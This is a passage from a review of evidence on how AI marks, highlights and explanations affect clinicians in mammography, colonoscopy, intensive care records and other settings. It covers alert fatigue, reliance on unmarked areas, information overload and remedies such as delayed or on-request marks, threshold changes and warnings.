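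Timing matters to doctors too. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

### How marks differ from alerts

Marks on a mammogram should be less tiring than prescribing alerts, which interrupt the doctor and usually need a click before she can continue. A mark doesn't interrupt the radiologist, who can ignore it without doing anything. General practitioners in the studies reviewed by *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) complained that reminders requiring a response disrupted their work. Alarms from patient monitors are even harder to ignore, but *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that some staff ignored them or switched them off after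 too many false alarms.

Some displays fall between an ordinary mark and a drug warning. The alert in the German PRAIM study, which radiologists had to accept or reject, is much closer to a drug warning. Findings about pop-ups probably apply better to this alert than to a circle that is on the image from the start.

Ordinary marks may still slow readers down. The British screening readers studied by Taib and colleagues took longer over images with more marks, though such images may also be harder to read. Fatigue with marks would also be harder to notice than fatigue with prescribing alerts, because prescribing software logs every override, while image software does not record when a radiologist glances at a mark and moves on.

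### Two thousand false marks for five cancers

The clearest similarity between marks and alerts is that most of them can be false. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms, with four images each, and five of the women have cancer. If the software places an average of 0.5 false marks on each image and marks 90% of the cancers, it would produce about 2,000 false marks while marking four or five cancers.

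False marks: 1,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 2,000

Marked cancers: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

The radiologists see about 440 false marks for every cancer that the software marks. Even if the software marks each cancer on two images, only 9 of the more than 2,000 marks per 1,000 women are true. At three seconds per false mark, the radiologists would spend 100 minutes on false marks for every 1,000 women.

The risk of alert fatigue depends heavily on how many false marks the software makes. In the earlier example, software with 90% specificity made about 20 false marks for each true one. Results from one system may therefore not apply to another, or to the same system with a different threshold.

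The example also shows why an override rate is almost useless for detecting fatigue from marks. Suppose radiologists dismiss every false mark, and the share of marked cancers they act on falls from 90% to 70% as they tire. They would miss about one more cancer per 1,000 women, but their override rate would rise only from 99.80% to 99.84%, counting one mark per cancer.

The measure Ray and colleagues propose could fail in the same way if researchers applied it to all marks together. Dismissing a false mark is an appropriate response, so a radiologist who ignored every mark would respond appropriately to 99.8% of them. Researchers have to count responses to correct marks separately.

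### Ignoring marks and relying on their absence

After long use of such software, a radiologist may stop responding to its marks or stop searching areas it hasn't marked. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use *compliance* to mean responding to an alarm and *reliance* to mean assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance. After seeing hundreds of circles around harmless tissue, a radiologist learns that a circle is weak evidence of cancer. Research cited by Ancker and colleagues suggests that this learning can be conscious or unconscious, and that people may adjust how often they respond to an alarm to match how often it is right. A radiologist who ignores the marks loses some time and the benefit of the marks, but she can still find as many cancers as she would without the software.

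A radiologist who often notices cancers that the software has left unmarked has a reason to keep searching for herself. If she rarely notices any, either because the software misses few or because she overlooks them too, she may come to treat an unmarked image as safe and neglect unmarked areas. Too many false marks can lead to a different problem, alert fatigue.

Radiologists who read screening examinations learn far more about the software's false marks than about its misses. A radiologist can usually recognise a false mark within seconds, but she may learn of a missed cancer years later or never. In the example, the software leaves one cancer unmarked for every 2,000 women. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would see two or three of these cancers, but at the time she would know only about the ones she found herself. She could easily come to distrust the software's marks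 while still trusting it when it marks nothing.

For images, there is stronger evidence that readers overlook unmarked findings than that they tire of highlights. The British readers overlooked unmarked cancers even though they had little experience of AI and so little time to tire of it. The trainees in the study by Hong and colleagues dismissed many correct marks, but nobody tested whether they dismissed more over time. They may have distrusted the software from the start or failed to recognise the disease.

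### False alarms in colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on alert fatigue from highlights comes from colonoscopy. The doctor (endoscopist) withdraws a camera through the bowel while AI software draws boxes around possible polyps on the live video. The boxes appear and vanish as the camera moves, so they distract more than a mark on a still image does. The main measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer.

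False alarms are very common in AI-assisted colonoscopy. One study cited in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* counted 25 for every true alarm. Other studies found about 27 per procedure, mostly caused by the bowel wall, but only 1.6 were relevant. They also found that false alarms added 1% to the time taken to withdraw the camera. Most highlights vanish too quickly to need a decision.

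The marks can still be useful. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 20% and cut the share of adenomas missed by 55%. Frequent false alarms evidently did not cancel the benefit in those trials. Some studies of everyday practice have found no improvement, though, and false alarms are one possible reason.

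*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested that explanation with two AI systems in 3,047 patients at a South Korean centre. Both systems had detected every lesion in earlier tests, but one produced about five times as many false alarms per video frame as the other.

| | No AI | AI with more false alarms (3.2%) | AI with fewer false alarms (0.6%) |
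|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients with harmless tissue removed, among those who had tissue removed | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

Only the system with fewer false alarms improved detection. Chung and colleagues suggest that endoscopists using the other system began to disregard its boxes. But those endoscopists removed more harmless tissue than usual, which they should not have done if they were ignoring the boxes. The boxes may instead have distracted them, which could happen in the first procedure. The study did not track responses over time, so it cannot separate distraction from fatigue. The two systems also differed in how long their false boxes stayed on the screen, and possibly in other ways.

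Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, examined the effect of time, but only within a working day. They analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by each procedure's place in the endoscopist's schedule.

| Adenoma detection rate | First to third procedure | Later procedures |
|---|---|---|
| With AI (880 procedures) | 49.9% | 39.9% |
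| Without AI (820 procedures) | 39.4% | 40.9% |

Detection with AI fell by 10 points as the day went on but barely changed without it, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Later in the day, the rate with AI was only one point below the 40.9% rate without it, as one would expect if endoscopists had stopped responding to the boxes but were still searching for themselves. If they had also been relying on the software to search, the rate should have fallen well below 40.9%.

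The evidence is still thin. It comes from a conference abstract about one hospital, and the abstract does not report whether endoscopists responded to fewer boxes later in the day. Patients with later appointments may also have differed between the two groups. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the difference between the two changes (a fall of 10.0 points with AI and a rise of 1.5 without it) is just short of statistical significance. Huang and colleagues adjusted for how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, but that does not remove these problems. If endoscopists recover overnight, a break or a shorter list might help, whereas fatigue that builds up over months would call for better highlights.

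Endoscopists' own reports do not settle whether highlights cause alert fatigue. In one study that the review of colonoscopy false alarms cites, AI on the main screen raised detection without making endoscopists feel more tired. But the study was not blinded, and supporters of the software wrote it. People can also feel alert while responding to fewer marks.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would track how the same clinicians respond to correct marks over months, starting when they first use the software. Such a study is hard to find in radiology or colonoscopy, though one may exist, so we don't know whether marks cause lasting alert fatigue.

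Cancer is so rare in screening that researchers could not practically run this test on one radiologist. To detect a fall from 90% to 70% in the share of marked cancers that radiologists respond to, they would need about 60 marked cancers in each of two periods, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. At 4.5 marked cancers per 1,000 women, each period would require about 13,000 examinations. A radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would need more than two and a half years per period, but a group of 20 would need only about seven weeks.

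Researchers would also need a comparison group without marks, because radiologists may recall fewer women over time for other reasons, such as pressure to reduce false alarms. They would need to follow the women long enough to learn which dismissed marks had been correct. PRAIM already has part of this information, since its radiologists had to accept or reject each alert. A monthly count of rejected alerts that later proved to be cancer would be a first test of alert fatigue in breast screening.

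## Does the added information overload clinicians?

Unlike alert fatigue, information overload can affect a clinician within a single case. Supporters say highlights reduce the load by picking out what matters on the screen. Critics say each highlight or explanation is one more thing to read, on top of the image, the patient's history and the AI's answer. Both could be right, depending on the display. Colouring 5 of 100 laboratory results adds almost nothing to read, but a chart of how 20 factors affected a prediction adds a lot.

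### How researchers measure overload

The simplest measure is the time a clinician spends on each case. Researchers also use questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Eye trackers provide another measure. Longer or more frequent fixations on one screen of a patient's record can reflect high mental demand, according to *Clinicians’ Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* (2026).

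Each of these measures can also change for reasons other than overload.

| Measure | Possible sign of overload | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Longer reading | More careful checking |
| Workload questionnaire | Higher rating | Harder cases, or dislike of the display |
| Gaze | More or longer fixations | A finding that deserves a closer look |
| Accuracy under time pressure | Larger drop with the display than without it | Less practice with the display |

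Reading time is especially easy to misinterpret. A longer reading may also be more accurate, as with the boxes that Matsumoto and colleagues tested. A short reading or a low workload rating may mean that the doctor accepted the AI's answer without checking it.

The most direct test for overload is to measure how highlights affect accuracy under time pressure. Suppose that radiologists with unlimited time read 80% of X-rays correctly without highlights and 84% with them, but with only 15 seconds per X-ray, they read 76% correctly without highlights and 72% with them. The highlights would then improve accuracy with unlimited time but reduce it under time pressure, as one would expect if they overloaded radiologists.

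Researchers have studied information overload less than other outcomes. Most user studies of explainable AI in healthcare measure understanding, trust and performance, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*.

### Highlighting data in intensive care

The strongest argument that highlights could reduce overload comes from patient records. King, Cooper and colleagues (2015), in *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Prototype*, cite a Canadian study in which the record of a typical intensive care patient gained 1,348 data points a day, or almost one a minute. They also cite a definition of overload in which even relevant information makes people less efficient once there is too much of it. By that definition, too many accurate highlights could also overload a doctor.

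King and colleagues (2020) argue in *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* that record systems do little to rank patient data, so physicians have to find and combine the important items themselves. Their software learns which data physicians looked for in earlier patients and highlights similar items for new ones. This might help an inexperienced doctor notice a result that a more experienced colleague would have looked up.

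King, Cooper and colleagues tested this idea in *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information* (2019). Eleven intensive care physicians reviewed 178 past cases and ticked the data they would want when presenting the patient at morning rounds. For each type of data with enough examples, such as glucose levels, the researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a physician would tick it. They built 80 models and kept the 25 that met their accuracy thresholds.

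Twelve physicians, five of whom had also helped with the training data, then prepared to present 18 other patients. Each physician saw each patient once, in one of three displays:

- all the data, without highlights
- all the data, with orange boxes around the items the models predicted to be relevant
- only the highlighted items

Preparation took an average of 140.4 seconds without highlights and 146.4 seconds with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87). When the software hid everything it had not highlighted, the average fell to 114.9 seconds, 18% less than without highlights. That reduction was significant only at the researchers' looser threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.09).

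Highlighting items while keeping all the data on the screen may still save a little time, since there were only 72 readings per display and they varied widely. The effect could be anywhere from 19 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations that treats the readings as independent. But only removing data clearly saved time. Physicians probably kept reading the unhighlighted items while they were visible.

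### What the hidden data contained

After presenting a patient from the reduced display, physicians saw the hidden data and could revise what they had said. In 13 of 72 cases (18.1%), they made a revision that they thought would have a major impact on the patient's care, and in another 20 (27.8%) they rated the impact as minor. King and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that the missing data had no impact or a minor one in about 82% of cases. For patients in intensive care, however, a major revision in almost one case in five is a serious drawback for a display that saves 25 seconds.

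The harm from initially withholding some data could be smaller than these revisions suggest. Physicians who saw all the data from the start were not given a second look, and some of them might also have revised their presentations if they had been. Physicians also rated the importance of their own revisions, and nobody else checked those ratings.

Physicians considered 52% of the highlighted items relevant, compared with 15% when the researchers simulated random highlighting. The highlights covered 77% of the relevant items for the 25 types of data that had a model, but only 43% across all types. When a result isn't highlighted, a physician can't tell whether the software rated it unimportant or had no model for it.

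King and colleagues do not expect hospitals to hide data completely, and used the display that did so only as an experiment. When four intensive care physicians tried the earlier prototype, some worried that colleagues would rely on the highlighted items and miss important details elsewhere. This risk is hard to separate from the time saving, because a doctor saves time by skipping the unhighlighted data and can then miss whatever is in it.

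### Reorganising the record instead

Software can also make a record easier to use by arranging it better. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence System to Optimize Clinician Review* (Chi, Chi and colleagues, 2021) tested AI-organised records with 12 gastroenterology physicians, some still in specialist training. The physicians answered clinical questions in 10.5 minutes with the AI version and 12.8 with the standard one (p = 0.02), according to Physician's Weekly. Eleven of the 12 preferred the AI version.

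Clinicians' accuracy was 83.7% with the AI version and 86.0% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but each figure is uncertain by more than four points in either direction, so accuracy may have dropped by several points.

Researchers have found similar benefits without machine learning. King and colleagues cite AWARE, a rule-based display that puts an intensive care patient's most important data on one screen. Physicians who used it to assess patients for suspected bleeding were faster and made fewer errors. Mazur, Mosaly and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, found that physicians had a significantly lower mental workload with an improved record system. These results make it plausible that record displays cause overload and that a better layout relieves it. They are weak evidence for highlights,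 which make some data stand out without rearranging the record.

### Charts of feature contributions

When a model makes a prediction from a patient's record, the explanation is often a chart instead of a highlight. Many of these charts use SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction, and divides it among the patient's features, such as age or blood pressure. Each feature's share is the change in the prediction when its value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

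For example, a model might estimate a patient's chance of needing a blood transfusion at 70%, when the average is 20%. The chart could explain the 50-point difference with bars of +30 points for low haemoglobin, +15 for the type of operation, +10 for age and −5 for the platelet count. A surgeon has to know that the bars start from the average patient's risk and that a negative bar lowers the estimate. She also has to remember that the chart describes the model, so correcting the haemoglobin would not necessarily cut the patient's risk by 30 points.

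A sentence such as "high risk, mainly because of low haemoglobin and the type of operation" is much easier to use, but it leaves out age and the platelet count. Like a highlight, it reduces clinicians' work because they don't have to decide for themselves what to focus on.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians that compared clinician-friendly explanations with raw SHAP charts for prescribing blood products before operations. The clinician-friendly explanations scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability.

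This fits the complaint that raw charts are hard to interpret, but none of the three scores measures overload. Doctors may accept more advice because they understand it better or because fluent sentences persuade them. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, written explanations made clinicians more likely to agree with wrong answers, so higher acceptance is not necessarily an improvement.

Barbu and colleagues also ran a small test in which five people with healthcare backgrounds used the same heart disease model through both a dashboard and a chatbot. Both interfaces used SHAP and two other explanation methods, but the dashboard displayed a lot of information at once, while the chatbot answered one question at a time.

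Participants found the chatbot easier to start with and more clearly focused on one patient, but they also liked that the dashboard showed information about the patient and the model as a whole side by side. All three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the chatbot and the dashboard. This suggests that the amount of information was not the main problem, because if it had been, participants should have preferred the chatbot. However, five people are too few to show what clinicians in general prefer, and testing without time pressure may make a crowded dashboard look better than it would in a busy clinic.

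### Two or three points of interest

The most specific complaints about overload from highlights come from a study of eye scans. In *Co-Annotator*, Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026) built software to help diagnose wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina and leak. They recorded where retina specialists looked on scans and trained a model to predict where they would look on new ones. The software showed this prediction as a coloured heat map that the reader could switch off, and a second model drafted a list of findings that the reader could edit.

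Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) tested the heat map alone, and eight tested it together with the drafted text. Three residents took part in both. In each test, the residents read 15 eyes without AI, 15 with it and 15 more without it. The table shows the averages for these three stages in order.

| | Heat map alone (10 residents) | Heat map and drafted text (8 residents) |
|---|---|---|
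| Total time per eye | 20.0 → 18.9 → 14.4 s | 26.0 → 22.1 → 19.6 s |
| Time to reach a diagnosis | 10.0 → 10.8 → 7.4 s | 10.8 → 13.3 → 7.4 s |
| Time spent editing the comment | 4.1 → 3.3 → 3.1 s | 7.2 → 2.4 → 5.7 s |
| Correct diagnoses | 93% → 89% → 90% | 83% → 93% → 88% |

The heat map alone did not significantly change speed or accuracy while it was available. Residents usually read the scan first and switched the map on afterwards, so the extra step of looking at it may have offset any time it saved.

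Residents read fastest after the researchers had taken the map away. Li and colleagues suggest that residents had learned where to look, though they acknowledge that practice could explain the gain. The map may also have slowed residents down. If practice had cut the time steadily from 20.0 to 14.4 seconds per eye, the middle stage, when residents had the map, would have taken about 17.2 seconds instead of 18.9. By that estimate, the map added less than two seconds per eye, but people rarely improve at such an even rate.

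The drafted text gave residents more to read, but they spent significantly less time on their comments. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because that time rose again when the draft was removed. The text replaced work that residents would otherwise have done themselves. They seemed to take longer to reach a diagnosis with both aids, 13.3 seconds instead of 10.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

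The residents also rated their effort on a four-point scale. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.91 with both aids (p = 0.047), whereas overload would raise it. However, the average was still 1.98 after the aids were removed, so practice may account for much of the fall.

The residents' comments were more critical than these figures. They found the heat map overwhelming. One wanted it to show only "2 or 3 main points of interest", and another wanted to filter it by type of finding. But residents also asked for more information about each highlighted spot, and one complained that "just telling me where to look isn't enough". A display with fewer highlights and a reason for each might satisfy both requests, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

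### X-ray reports filled in by AI

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of six radiology residents and two medical students as they reported on the same 35 chest X-rays in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. The participants wrote free text in one session, filled in a template in another, and corrected a template that AI had filled in in the third. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

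| | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AI's suggestions made readers more accurate without slowing them down. The template alone saved 51 seconds, and adding the AI saved another 12 seconds on average, though this extra saving was not statistically significant among the four more experienced residents.

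Gaze did not differ significantly between the two kinds of template, so readers showed no clear sign of extra mental effort with the AI or of having stopped looking at the X-ray. They also did not accept every suggestion, because they would then have scored 0.81, as the AI did alone.

This is a weak test of overload, because the AI added hardly any information. The ordinary template already had an entry in every field, usually "none", and the AI replaced some of these entries with its own. The software also didn't highlight anything on the X-ray, so the gain in accuracy came from the AI's advice, not from highlighting.

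### Complaints without a measured loss

So far, the evidence that highlights overload clinicians comes mainly from complaints. The residents who tested the eye-scan software called its heat map overwhelming, and the trainees in the study by Hong and colleagues rated the display they were most accurate with as the most visually tiring. None of the experiments on records, eye scans or X-ray reports showed that too much information made clinicians less accurate. Rainey and colleagues found that a heat map lowered accuracy, but its timing and the poor model behind it are likelier causes than the amount of information.

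These studies were too small to rule out overload. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% would require about 1,100 independent readings with each display, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. King and colleagues had 72, Li and colleagues at most 150, and Khoobi and colleagues 280, all from only 8 to 12 clinicians per test. Comparing the same readers on the same cases would lower the number needed, though probably not to as few as 72.

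The participants also worked in calm conditions without a time limit, though the researchers recorded how long they took. A display that a doctor can manage in a quiet room could still overload her on a ward, where a phone may be ringing and another patient waiting. To test this, researchers would need to keep the AI's answer the same, vary the number of highlights, and give clinicians a strict time limit on half of the cases.

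## Can timing, thresholds and warnings prevent the harms?

Hospitals can try to limit neglect and alert fatigue without switching highlights off. They can show marks later, change the score at which a mark appears, warn clinicians about the software's errors, or hide output that is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on clinicians.

| Remedy | Tests on clinicians | Tests on lay volunteers |
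|---|---|---|
| Marks after an unaided first look | One small study, in sleep medicine | Yes |
| Marks only on request | Yes, in mammography | Yes |
| A different threshold | One threshold in real use, another simulated | Yes, with coloured dots |
| Warnings about errors | Apparently none | Yes |
| Hiding uncertain output | Apparently none | Apparently none |

### Marks after an unaided first look

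If the software shows its marks only after the radiologist has searched the image and formed an opinion, they cannot draw her gaze during that search. But if she knows the marks are coming, she may search less carefully because she expects the software to mark whatever she overlooks.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether people search less thoroughly when they know CAD marks will follow. Fifty-two lay volunteers searched artificial images for clusters of calcium specks, with and without CAD. In the CAD condition, they looked at each image unaided before the marks appeared. Eye tracking of 48 volunteers showed that they covered significantly less of the image in this first look than when they searched without CAD.

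The less thorough first look did not measurably reduce detection. With CAD, volunteers found more of the marked targets and about as many of the unmarked ones (p = 0.38). They may have made up for the shorter search once the marks appeared. But *Suspicious minds*, a follow-up study by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), found that they also made more false alarms.

Radiologists may take a similar risk. In the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists looked at less of the breast when they used AI. RSNA mentions separate measurements from before and after the radiologists activated the marks, so some of the narrower search may have happened before any mark was visible. A low AI score could also have narrowed the search, since Gommers thinks low scores reassured the radiologists.

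Psychologists at the University of Warwick compared the timings directly in experiments published in 2022. In one, 20 young volunteers judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer, under each of two conditions. Red boxes were correct, misplaced or missing in the same proportions as in the earlier mammogram experiments by Kunar and colleagues.

Only the timing of the boxes differed between the conditions. In one, any box appeared with the image. In the other, volunteers first answered without it, then always saw the image again, with the box if there was one, and gave a final answer.

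Volunteers missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared from the start and 21% when they appeared later, with no clear difference in false alarms. The benefit came mainly from images with a misplaced box. The delay made no clear difference on images without a box, so there is little sign that it stops readers from taking a missing mark as reassurance. When the box was on the cancer, misses rose from 6% to 11% with the delay, perhaps because volunteers stuck to their first answer.

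Volunteers took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and 0.5 seconds over the final one, so they probably did not search the image again. The researchers suggest that a misplaced box convinced some volunteers that they had missed something. Because volunteers answered only "present" or "absent", a "present" prompted by harmless tissue would have counted as finding the cancer. In a clinic, the same mistake could lead to a biopsy of the wrong spot.

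Whether delaying the marks is worthwhile depends on how many cancers the software marks correctly. The delay lowered detection of correctly marked cancers by 5 percentage points. The published averages imply that it raised detection of the others by roughly 15 to 28 points, depending on how the researchers calculated those averages. Delaying the marks would therefore reduce misses only if the software correctly marked fewer than about 74% to 85% of cancers, by the same break-even method used for the letter searches. With software that correctly marks 95%, the delay would add three or four misses per 100 cancers. These figures are only a rough guide, because radiologists may react differently from students who judge a mammogram in about a second.

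The American experience with older CAD is another reason for caution. Radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram unaided before looking at the marks, but the large studies still found little or no benefit.

### Early and late help in sleep medicine

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of AI help with eight professionals who analyse sleep recordings. The participants marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. The software highlighted stretches in which an arousal probably began, either from the start of the analysis or as a quality check after the participant had analysed the recording alone. For each timing, one version of the software gave explanations and confidence scores and another did not.

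Giving help as a later check brought the total number of arousals closer to the reference count. In that later check, help with explanations also improved performance on individual arousals by about 30% over help without them. The later check took longer, which is unsurprising because participants had already done the whole task once. Most participants preferred help from the start.

Each combination of timing and explanation used a different patient's recording, which makes the combinations harder to compare. The software on its own missed 11 of 209 arousals (5%) in the recording used for the later check with explanations, and 57 of 230 (25%) in the one used for early help with explanations. The researchers adjusted for the software's performance on each recording, but one recording may also be harder for people than another.

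Participants also worked through both recordings with a later check before the two with early help, so practice could explain some of the time saved by early help. The researchers measured accuracy against the same annotations they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows its suggestions. The study gives some support to a later check for reviewing long recordings, but little guidance on when to show a mark on a mammogram.

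### Marks on request

Software can also keep its marks hidden until the reader asks. Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) built a workstation that let readers click on a suspicious spot (*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*). If the software had a finding there, it showed it and rated how likely it was to be malignant.

False marks then do little harm, because most stay hidden. The mark also helps the reader judge whether something she has already noticed is cancer. But the software cannot alert her to a lesion she has not noticed.

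The best evidence for marks on request comes from a study in which nine screening radiologists and three residents in the Netherlands read 200 mammograms, half of them normal (HealthDay, *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection*, 2013). The study measured performance as part of the area under an ROC curve that credits readers only for pointing to the right place. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) reports that this rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with marks on request (p = 0.009) but did not change with automatic marks. The software was older CAD, so the result may not apply to current AI, whose automatic marks are better.

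Showing the software's marks on request did not help lay volunteers find more targets. In a 2020 study, Du-Crow and colleagues gave just over 40 volunteers artificial images to search. The software had marks for 36 of the 40 targets and about two false marks per image. Volunteers found 65.7% of the targets with marks on request and 67.3% without marks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

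Their clicks help explain why. The typical volunteer uncovered only 15 of the 36 correct marks, because people cannot ask about a target they have not seen. The typical volunteer also uncovered just 10 of the 200 false marks, so the method kept most false marks hidden. More than 100 of their clicks revealed no mark, and they reported a target after only about 1% of those clicks. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that volunteers took the lack of a mark as reassurance. That was usually correct, but it would be harmful for the few targets the software had missed.

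A second experiment added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image, which might have helped volunteers judge when to look harder. They spent longer on images with high scores but did not find a significantly greater share of the targets overall. They also raised at least a third more false alarms on images with scores above 7.

The two lines of evidence may be compatible because the tasks differed. A radiologist often notices a mass and then has to decide whether it is harmless, and marks shown on request can help with that decision. The volunteers mainly struggled to find the target, in artificial images with no anatomy to guide them.

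Readers also have to use the feature. In another of the Warwick experiments, volunteers could ask to see any box after giving their first answer, but did so for only 34% of images. They were not significantly more likely to ask when a cancer was present. They missed more cancers than when boxes appeared automatically (32% versus 26%) but had a lower false alarm rate (17% versus 30%). The researchers discarded about 14% of the data, mostly answers given in under a fifth of a second, so some volunteers were evidently rushing.

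A better test may come from reader studies that compare showing AI information as soon as a case opens with showing it on request. Gommers and her colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center announced these studies in 2025, according to RSNA, but do not seem to have published results yet. Matsumoto and colleagues recommend that product information should state how each display mode could affect reading.

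### Raising or lowering the threshold

A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked, so fewer are at risk of being overlooked. It also produces more false marks, which could cause alert fatigue. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports figures from the GEMINI study, in which software flagged examinations for an additional review by senior readers. The programme used a low threshold, and the researchers then simulated a higher one.

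| | Higher threshold (simulated) | Lower threshold (used) |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged | 896 | 1,345 |
| Women recalled | 45 | 55 |
| Additional cancers found | 10 | 11 |
| Flags per additional cancer | 90 | 122 |

The lower threshold led to one more cancer diagnosis and 449 more reviews. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than an average routine reading of 59 seconds. The readers dismissed over half of the flags after checking each woman's earlier mammograms. But these flags went to a separate reviewer, so the study cannot show how a change of threshold would affect a radiologist who sees marks during her own reading.

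The Transpara figures in the FDA's file allow a rough estimate of that effect. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. At the strictest setting, the software would fail to flag about 12 of the cancers and wrongly flag about 300 women. At the loosest, it would fail to flag only one or two cancers but wrongly flag nearly 3,000 women.

If radiologists lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on cancers the software misses, as the British screening readers did, the looser setting would prevent about three misses due to neglect. But that benefit would disappear if the share of flagged cancers that radiologists recall fell by only five or six percentage points. Nobody has measured whether so many false marks would cause such a fall.

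Readers may rely more on software that rarely misses anything, so a lower threshold might also make them more likely to overlook the cancers that remain unmarked. In the dot experiments, changing the threshold had no detectable effect, but grading the marks helped.

Taib and colleagues conclude from the British readers' results that thresholds should take account of the harm done by missed cancers. But lowering the threshold can help only to a limited extent, since the software in their study missed 14 cancers even at a threshold of 10 out of 100.

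Screening researchers often set thresholds for reasons other than preventing these harms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a study whose researchers set one threshold to exclude about half of all examinations from human reading and another to send as many cases to consensus discussion as ordinary double reading did. Both thresholds control workload, but neither is based on how radiologists respond to marks.

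More marks also do not guarantee more diagnoses, because radiologists can dismiss correct marks. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that older CAD helped radiologists make fewer errors but that they ignored more than two thirds of its marks.

The same can happen when a person reviews the AI's decisions. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a study in which AI replaced the second radiologist and 22 British readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. The readers overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women whose cancer was found before or at the next screening. A lower threshold would not have helped those women, because the AI had already recommended recall.

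### Warning clinicians about errors

A warning costs almost nothing and requires no change to the software. In experiments published in 2023, Warwick psychologists tested whether a warning could make people rely less on marks. As in the timing experiments, lay volunteers looked for masses in mammograms, and the marks were red boxes that could be correct, misplaced or missing.

The first experiment used a mild warning. Half of the 40 volunteers read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers. The others read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups did not differ significantly in misses or false alarms.

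The second experiment, with 40 volunteers, used a much stronger message. One group read that the boxes were accurate and that volunteers should use them. The other read that the boxes were often wrong, that people relied on them instead of searching properly, and that volunteers should ignore them. When the box was misplaced, the warned group missed fewer cancers (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms (p = 0.03) than the other group. Correct boxes still helped both groups about equally.

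Half of those images contained a cancer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with cancer in only 10% of images, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer had a significant effect on misses. Cancer is much rarer than that in real screening, so a warning may do more to prevent unnecessary recalls than missed cancers.

The warning also had no clear effect in either experiment on how often volunteers found cancers in images without a box. It made them more sceptical of boxes, but apparently did not make them search harder when there was none. A warning about the software's misses, such as one describing the kinds of cancer it tends to leave unmarked, might work better, but the Warwick researchers did not test one.

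It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the warning. The comparison group had read praise for the boxes and an instruction to use them, and no group received neutral instructions. The praise may have increased reliance as much as the warning reduced it. A hospital might therefore benefit from toning down the manufacturer's claims about the software.

It is unknown whether a warning's effect would last through months of work. The volunteers read the warning just before they started, while a radiologist might hear it once in a training session and then read thousands of mammograms. She would rarely learn which cancers the software had missed, so her daily experience would tend to contradict a warning about unmarked areas. Repeating the message on the screen might help at first, but it would then be another alert that radiologists could dismiss.

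According to RSNA, Gommers recommends training radiologists to interpret AI output critically and says they need to feel accountable for their own decisions. Neither measure has evidence comparable to the Warwick experiments, and even those experiments included no clinicians.

### Hiding output that is likely to be wrong

The last remedy is to show the AI's output only when it is likely to be right. MASAI and PRAIM already limit their marks and alerts to the most suspicious examinations. Selective display would instead depend on the software's confidence in its result, which can be high when it rates a breast as healthy and low when it assesses a suspicious mass. If the software hid low-confidence results, clinicians would see less wrong advice.

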